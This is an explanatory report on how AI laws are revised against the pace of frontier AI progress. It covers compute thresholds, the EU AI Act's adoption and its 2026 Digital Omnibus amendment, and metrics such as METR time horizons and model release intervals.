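# Lawmaking, regulatory revision and the pace of frontier AI progress

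## How laws on AI are revised, and how fast frontier AI moves

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence require the companies that build the most capable AI models to do things such as assess a model's dangers and report serious incidents. The European Union adopted the broadest of these laws, the AI Act, in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower ones, and the US federal government has made and withdrawn rules. Writing such a law usually takes years, while developers release new models within weeks of each other. Most of these laws therefore include a way to update them, such as letting the executive change a number, requiring a yearly review or having an agency issue guidance. How well a law works over time depends a good deal on which method its drafters chose.

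### Compute thresholds and frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is hard to use in law because the group changes with every release, and a company needs to know before it builds a model whether the duties will apply. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have settled on counting the arithmetic used to train a model. During training, a developer runs a very large set of examples through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, after each mistake. Each addition or multiplication this takes is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole training run is the model's training compute.

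A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to identify "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. California's law uses 10^26. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold and five times California's.

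The word "compute" can also mean the number of calculations a processor performs per second, or the hardware itself, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. The thresholds apply to the total number of calculations, so a small cluster of chips running for months can reach the same total as a large one running for weeks.

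Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, which makes it a convenient trigger for legal duties. But training compute is an input, and it now predicts a model's capabilities less well. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

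### The routes for changing a rule

The slowest way to revise a law is to pass a new statute. In the EU, the Commission proposes a text, which the Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers must both approve. In the United States, both chambers of Congress or of a state legislature pass a bill, and the president or governor normally signs it. A new statute can change anything in an earlier one, including what duties it imposes and on whom.

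Legislatures can also hand part of this work to the executive in advance. The European Commission can use a delegated act to change "non-essential" parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure, as Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) explains. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. The nearest American equivalent is an agency rule. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and then issues a final rule. An agency can do this only if a statute already gives it the power.

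Guidance is even quicker. An authority publishes its interpretation of a vague term, and companies tend to follow it because the same authority may later judge their conduct. Drafters sometimes leave terms vague so that guidance can clarify them. Verfassungsblog listed vague wording in the AI Act's annexes as one way to let the Commission make adjustments later.

The documents that a law requires companies to write for themselves can change fastest of all. Such a law requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing the risks of its models, but leaves the details to the company, which can revise them whenever the law's conditions allow. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most did so voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require it by law.

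The faster ways of revising rules carry less legal authority. A company cannot exempt itself from a law, guidance cannot change a number that a statute fixes, and a delegated act cannot change a law's essential elements. Verfassungsblog also identifies a democratic drawback: when the Commission amends a law by delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which give EU law its electoral backing, never actively approve the change. It responds that both keep a veto, and that a law which stays current may serve the public better. How quickly a rule can be revised therefore depends largely on where the drafters placed it. Changing a number in the body of a statute takes new legislation unless the statute gives somebody the power to change it.

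### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The term has been in use since at least 2011, when the legal scholar Gary Marchant described successive waves of technical change washing over regulators. An older idea, the Collingridge dilemma, underlies it. In 1982, Collingridge argued that the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and that by then it is too entrenched to change easily (cited in Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025, *Governing rapid technological change*). The pacing problem is a reason for lawmakers to act sooner, but the Collingridge dilemma implies that they would then know less about the risks.

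Bengio and colleagues describe the conflict for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to harm in the meantime. They add that fast development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern. A quicker procedure helps little if an agency has no staff who can use it.

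Most of the European experts who answered a mid-2024 survey by Ojanen and colleagues thought it likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. The survey was a Policy Delphi, which is run in rounds to map where experts disagree. The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions, and 22 answered the first round. Of these, 45% thought the outcome likely and 36% very likely, for a total of 81%, or 18 people. The other four chose the middle of the scale. Most respondents (86%) also thought the outcome undesirable.

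The panel was small, most of those invited did not reply, and only two respondents came from industry, so the result is better read as a sign of what European policy specialists thought in 2024 than as a forecast. The respondents' comments are more useful than the percentage. One noted that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many still thought it rushed and premature. But another argued that a market left alone until adoption is widespread may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

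One respondent rejected the premise that law lags behind innovation, saying that this is an old claim, is not universally true, and rests on a misunderstanding of what regulation is for. In the respondent's view, a law sets out a society's values and expectations, and new technologies have to align with them. The respondent pointed to the EU's data protection regulation and the AI Act, neither of which is tied to a particular technology.

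The objection is strong for the general duties in an AI law, because an obligation to assess and reduce serious risks needs no rewriting when a better model appears. It is much weaker for the parts that contain a quantity, a list of uses or a definition of a kind of system, because those parts determine who owes the duty. Someone also has to work out what a general duty requires of current models. The 19 respondents in the panel's second round leaned towards the same view. Asked what would keep EU regulation flexible and up to date, 84% rated sufficient resources for the enforcing authorities as somewhat or very important and 78% gave that rating to updates through delegated acts and similar measures, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI.

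Verfassungsblog mentions slowing the technology down as another way to close the gap. It focuses on faster regulation because that is less controversial, but argues that policymakers lose useful options if they dismiss an emergency brake on development or deployment out of hand.

### How fast frontier AI moves in 2026

Three measures give a sense of the pace of AI progress that lawmakers have to cope with: the computation used to train models, the difficulty of the work models can do, and the time between releases.

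Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as updated on 5 November 2026. At that rate, a tenfold increase, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, takes about 17 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is fourfold to sixfold growth a year, so the increase could take between 15 and 20 months.

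Growth in compute may slow. About a third of the increase since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense. It expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029), unless they compensate with more chips. Slower growth in compute would not necessarily mean slower gains in ability. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Models without that technique have gained 6 points a year.

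The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. In simplified form the curve is

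p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The value h is the model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It describes how hard a task the model can manage. It does not describe how long the model can run unattended, and AI models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

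In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023. By May the best models had exceeded the range of the test, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements, which includes much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks.

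These numbers need some care because the models did worse on work requiring judgment in the same November update. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

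For questions about the speed of law, the growth rate of AI time horizons matters more than their level, and it is also the more robust estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal proportional increases in the horizon can differ in difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed that range some time ago, so this affects the early part of the trend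 more than the recent part. Naam also disputes the growth rate, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolation predicted. METR's doubling time may therefore be too short for messy real work.

Releases have sped up too. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic between the start of 2026 and 22 September, an average of one every 19 days, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The article cites a chart that puts the two companies' average interval at 73 days in 2023. Adding at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers brings the 2026 interval down to about six days. The count uses "flagship" loosely, since it includes cheaper siblings of models that were only weeks old. A single product line is a steadier measure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5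 on 22 September, roughly two months apart.

*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports, from the cloud company Vercel's data, that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are largely software developers, who switch more readily than a hospital or a bank would. Still, an authority that spends half a year studying one model may finish after many of the model's users have left. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model and has skipped some notable ones for lack of capacity.

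The pace of progress can also change. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A legislature acting on the finding would have to take much of it on trust.

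### How rules go stale

Technical change affects fixed rules through drift and capability jumps. Drift is a gradual change in what a rule covers as the technology advances under an unchanged text. Suppose a legislature sets a compute threshold at the size of the largest training run in the world. Some 17 months later, on Epoch AI's trend, the largest run is ten times that size, so the rule also covers models trained with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Nobody decided on this change, but it is predictable, and a legislature can prepare for it with a scheduled review or a formula. A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that comes well ahead of the earlier trend. Scheduled reviews offer little protection against a jump, because the next one may be a year away. A jump may also go unnoticed for a while, since Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably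 and that tests before release do not reliably show what a model will do in use.

A rule with a compute threshold can become outdated by covering too many companies as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, which halves the hardware cost of a given training run about every 1.7 years. A threshold that once applied to a few very rich companies comes to apply to smaller ones whose models are far from the frontier. These companies bear costs that the drafters never intended, and the regulator spreads its staff over models of little concern. Raising the threshold would fix this, and is simple in principle.

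A threshold that counts only the computation used in the original training run may also miss a dangerous model if developers get large gains from refinement after training or from more computation when the model is used. Raising the threshold makes this worse, and lowering it brings in many harmless models. The rule needs a further criterion, such as results on capability tests, and somebody with the power to apply it.

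The most serious failure is to regulate the wrong thing. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it designed the rules for systems with a specific purpose and did not define general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT was released, legislators had to add new provisions to the bill, because changing a list or a number could not have fitted general-purpose models into rules based on intended uses. If the law had already been in force, the same change would probably have required another statute.

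Revision lag is a common measure for comparing such revisions across jurisdictions. It runs from the date of the evidence behind a revision to the day the revised rule first binds anyone. The usual count starts at the formal proposal, but revision lag starts earlier because evidence ages while officials gather and debate it. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 covers research published before December 2025, so an official who relied on it in November 2026 was using material about a year old. The lag also ends later than the signing of the law, since many laws give companies months or years before the duties apply.

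A quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of length L. At the rates of late 2026, frontier training compute grows fivefold over a twelve-month lag. In the same period, the length of task that models can complete grows about tenfold on the 3.6-month doubling time, or sevenfold on METR's January estimate of 131 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic together release about 19 more flagship models. Over a one-month lag, compute grows by about 14%, and task length by about 21% on the 3.6-month doubling time. The formula assumes steady growth, but after a capability jump, most of the change has already happened when the lag begins, so the old rule applies to the new capability throughout the lag.

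## The EU AI Act: three years to pass, and amended before it fully applied

The EU took a little over three years to turn the AI Act from a proposal into law. Two years later, it amended the Act through the same full procedure, this time in about eight months. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI ("omnibus" is EU jargon for a law that changes several others at once). It came into force six days before duties on many "high-risk" uses of AI were due to start.

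| Stage | AI Act | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Parliament's negotiating position | 14 June 2023 (26 months later) | 26 March 2026 (4 months later) |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 (6 months later) | 7 May 2026 (6 weeks later) |
| Council's final vote | 21 May 2024 (5 months later) | 29 June 2026 (8 weeks later) |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 (10 weeks later) | 27 July 2026 (4 weeks later) |
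| Whole procedure | about 39 months | about 8 months |

### How general-purpose models entered a law about uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on high-risk ones, required transparency for some others and left the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a toy (Annex I of the Act), or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity, according to the Joint Research Centre,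 the Commission's scientific service. They must also show that they comply before putting the system on the market.

This scheme made no provision for general-purpose models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the first calls to regulate them came in August 2021. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, added an article on the subject soon afterwards, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, by Verfassungsblog's figures, and general-purpose models became one of the most contested parts of the bill.

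Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the 2021 approach and added rules for generative AI and "foundation models", according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). "Foundation models" was the usual term at the time for general-purpose models. The bill then went to a trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission that settles most EU laws. Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Several member states, including France and Germany, objected, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

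In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed an alternative in a joint paper. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models instead of what they called "untested norms", and argued that a technology-neutral law should regulate applications. That argument fairly reflected the Commission's original idea. The weakness of regulating applications is that a company building a recruitment tool on somebody else's model would be responsible for flaws it could neither inspect nor fix.

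The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, and the final talks opened on 6 December. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) lists twelve topics still to settle, including foundation models and delegated acts, so the negotiators decided within the same few days what the law would require of the newest models and who could update it. Agence Europe reported that they settled the foundation-model question within the first 22 hours and that Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the deal set duties for general-purpose models and created a new risk category, systemic risk.

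Most of the 2021 design survived. Chapters II to IV of the finished Act contain the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency rules, and Chapter V covers general-purpose models. The Act now regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). But legislators changed the definition of an AI system to follow the one proposed by the OECD, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

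About a year passed between ChatGPT's release and the political agreement on general-purpose models. That is quick for a new chapter in a law covering 27 countries, and it was possible because the bill was still being negotiated. The Act's bans applied from 2 February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine the providers of those models from 2 August 2026. The revision lag, counted from ChatGPT's release, was 32 months for the duties on general-purpose models, 20 of them after the political agreement, and 44 months for the fines.

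### Late standards and a fixed date

The high-risk duties were to follow on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products. These duties are general. For example, a system must be accurate and robust, but the Act leaves technical standards to specify how a company achieves and demonstrates this. A company that follows a "harmonised standard", one written by the European standards bodies and published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law.

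The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, seven months before legislators agreed on the Act. The bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first standard, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was 41 months after the request and ten weeks after the duties had been due to start. The other standards were still in preparation.

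Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives both delays as the reason for amending the Act. The EU had to revise the timetable because its own preparations had fallen behind, not because AI had changed.

Postponing it required a new statute because the date was set in Article 113, which the Commission may not supplement or amend by delegated act.

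To avoid the same problem again, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it had formally decided that adequate standards or other tools were available. They would apply six months after the decision for the listed uses and twelve months after it for products. If no decision came, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Companies therefore could not tell when their obligations would begin. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a guide from the law firm William Fry, noted that the timing of the decision was unknown and recommended that clients keep preparing.

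Business groups disagreed about this trigger. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to the standards, while CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. On 13 March 2026, the Council chose fixed dates. Parliament's committees did the same five days later, having judged that the trigger created unacceptable uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). Both chose the Commission's fallback dates, the latest on which the duties could have started under its plan, so the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

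### What the Omnibus changed

The amendment delayed the duties on listed high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those on products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The listed-use rules will therefore start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

Some effects will outlast the delay, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design. Under the old dates, the maker would have had to launch it before August 2026 to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not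 last long for AI products that change every few months, but software that a provider rarely changes could keep it for years.

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk. It leaves AI in machinery mainly to the EU's machinery law and gives small and medium-sized companies simpler paperwork. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gains detailed powers over AI systems as well, including powers to inspect, fine and impose daily penalties. A new ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026.

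The final text changes very little for general-purpose models. Articles 51 to 55, which determine which of these models carry systemic risk and what their providers must do, are unchanged from 2024. The law firm Steptoe (2026) advises clients that the Omnibus does not defer those duties. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice for such models by a formal legal act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A new annex includes AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, as an example under one of the codes that show which technologies an assessment body is competent to check.

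### Why it took eight months

Much of the pressure to finish the Omnibus came from a deadline that the original Act never had. If Parliament and Council had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have started without standards. Settling the new timetable before that date was one of their main priorities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). They only just managed it. The Official Journal published the Omnibus on 24 July, and a clause brought it into force on the third day after publication. With the twenty-day wait that applied to the AI Act, it would have taken effect on 13 August, eleven days after the start of the duties it was meant to postpone.

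The Commission also took evidence for only four weeks, in the autumn of 2025, and made no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt notes that not all stakeholders agreed, and that the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment when it has a choice between policy options. It had such a choice here, since the legislators later chose a different option.

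Postponement was the easy part, and the Council and Parliament's committees had settled on identical dates by 18 March. But a dispute over how to assess AI inside regulated products broke up one round of the trilogue, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators kept to their timetable partly by handing some of that technical question back to the Commission, which must decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties a product maker can skip because another EU law already gives the same protection.

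New rules can also pass quickly, not just delays. The ban on sexual images was not in the Commission's proposal, but the Council added it in March, Parliament wanted one too, and the two agreed on a text by 7 May. The package also includes several pages of new powers for the AI Office. Parliament approved the whole package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

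So the EU can legislate in eight months when missing a deadline would cause problems and the main parties already want much the same thing. Whether it could rewrite the duties on frontier models that quickly is still unknown, because the Omnibus did not rewrite them. Three large member states opposed binding rules for such models in late 2023, which suggests that it would take longer. The eight months are also counted from the proposal. Counted from April 2025, when the standards bodies missed their first deadline, the revision took about fifteen months, even though its central element was two dates.

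### Was the delay justified?

The argument for waiting is mostly practical. Without standards, each company has to guess what "accurate" or "robust" requires, and learns whether it was right only when an authority investigates. Small companies, unlike large ones, often cannot afford the lawyers and engineers needed to make that guess. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) defends the new dates, arguing that standards and other support should be in place before the rules apply, and estimates that the changed timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Niestadt reports that Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also thought the extension reasonable.

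The delay harms the people the rules are meant to protect. If a faulty system rejects someone for a job or a loan in 2027, they will not have the Act's high-risk safeguards, though other laws may give them some rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and citizens and non-governmental groups had disputed the need for it when the Commission asked for evidence.

On balance, the case for some delay is good, because duties that companies cannot interpret and authorities cannot enforce protect few people. The case for exempting existing systems is weaker. Providers might need until December 2027 because standards are lacking, but that does not explain why a system launched shortly before that date should escape the requirements afterwards.

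### Three criticisms of the Act's design

In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht argued that the EU's drafters kept fitting the Act to the way developers were building AI at the time, and that developers then changed their approach. The drafters first wrote rules for systems made for particular uses, and then general-purpose models arrived. They added a compute threshold and duties to complete before release, but developers turned to models that use more computation while answering and are updated often. In his view, this made the new provisions burdensome and confusing, and the code of practice then had to adjust them.

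He is right about the sequence, but the early work was not wasted. A program that ranks job applicants raises the same concerns about bias and error whether it runs on a narrow or a general model, so the use-based rules are still relevant. The criticism applies more strongly to the compute threshold in Article 51, although the problem has been limited so far because the largest models still take far more computation to train than the threshold. The threshold is more likely to miss a smaller model that newer methods have made dangerous.

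In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, disputes the claim that the Act is "future-proof". He argues that its drafters mistook breadth for resilience. A broad definition of AI may look safe in 2025 but be irrelevant by 2027, and large language models had already broken the Act's original structure once. He adds that the mechanisms for updating the Act are poor because reviews happen only once a year, delegated acts are slow and often politicised, and the Commission controls the process. He says a pause exposes these flaws but does not fix them.

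Schrepel's worry about the definition of AI has not come true so far. The Omnibus left that definition alone and rewrote the definition of a safety component, which had risked covering too many systems. The risk-based approach still governs most of the Act, so it did not "collapse", to use Schrepel's word. The Omnibus does support his complaint about repairing the Act, since moving two dates took a full statute. It also shows why adaptable rules are hard to get. The Commission proposed a date that would adjust to events, but legislators rejected it because companies could not plan around it.

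In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says she thinks the Act is too demanding on high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. This is largely accurate for the core requirements, since the duties on risk management, human oversight and accuracy will apply from December 2027 much as legislators wrote them in 2024. But "cosmetic" is too strong for the machinery rules or the AI Office's new powers, and consumer and digital-rights groups complained that the Commission's proposal loosened the Act far too much.

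The extra time can help if the problem was missing standards and authorities, provided that people use it to put them in place. It will not improve the requirements themselves if they are excessive, as Raposo believes. The first standard appeared fourteen months before the new deadline. The Omnibus asks the Commission to have the remaining support ready "in due time", but it sets no consequence if the standards bodies are late again. The new dates are in the same article as the old ones, so only another statute can change them.

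## The EU's compute threshold and the power to change it

The Commission needed a new statute to move the high-risk dates, but since 1 August 2024 it has been able to change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although by mid-2025 the number of models above it had grown from four to more than thirty, and France and Germany had asked for a higher figure.

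### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These capabilities should be assessed with benchmarks and other technical tools.

The standard set by the definition rises with each better model. But nobody can benchmark a model that does not exist yet, so Article 51 adds a presumption based on training compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. This threshold has not changed since 2023, even though the standard in the definition has risen considerably.

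The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, its online edition of the amended text:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

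The two weeks can start before training has finished, and the provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Commission's guidelines. Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, that a developer typically knows whether a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

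A provider in the category must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open-source developer also loses its exemption from some ordinary paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when a provider hears that the Commission has accepted its rebuttal. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

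The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel that advises it. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, such as benchmark results and the model's reach. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

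Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. The Commission's page for the article links to its guidelines but not to a list, so the page doesn't show whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold.

The right to rebut the presumption gives the threshold some flexibility. According to the FAQ, a provider may argue simply that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and that argument gets easier to make every year. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023, but Grok 4 took about forty times as much. But each provider has to make the argument separately and meet the obligations in the meantime, and the Commission has to examine every case. If most models just above the threshold could rebut the presumption, the procedure would no longer be exceptional and the threshold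 would be too low.

### How much training 10^25 FLOP is

Erben and colleagues set out two ways to calculate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × L × U

where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each, L is the length of the training run and U is the share of peak speed that the developer actually achieves, usually between 20% and 60%. The other starts from the model:

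C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights in use and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each token costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction.

Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size passes the EU threshold in about 18 days. In July 2024, xAI became the first to install a cluster of 100,000 such chips, which at 40% of peak speed passes the threshold in about three days.

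When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods' results can differ by up to a factor of two, so a model near the threshold could fall on either side depending on the method. This matters less than how old the threshold is.

### More models above the line

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries. Sorting them by announcement date shows how the group grew while the threshold stayed the same.

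| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 (political agreement on the Act) | 4 |
| 1 August 2024 (the Act enters into force) | about 15 |
| End of 2024 | about 20 |
| Mid-2025 (just before the duties apply) | 33 |

The counts are approximate. Many developers disclose too little to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it. It counts a model and its refined variants as one model.

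The four models from 2023 were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2, all at or near the frontier. By mid-2025 the list ranged from Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, to Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. The same legal presumption applied to all the models in that 46-fold range.

Erben and colleagues projected the total number of models above the threshold for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with an uncertainty range that ran from 25 to 2,007. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

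### Capable models below the line

The threshold covers more and more ordinary models, but it can also miss strong ones. The Act counts only computation that improves a model before deployment, so it leaves out the extra computation a model uses when it answers, for instance to produce many solutions and choose the best.

Compute used to refine a model after the main training run counts toward the threshold, but refinement takes little compute for what it achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while usually using about 1% of the original run's compute. On those figures, a refined model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unrefined one at the threshold. Reasoning models take more refinement, and Erben and colleagues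 put the share at about 20% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

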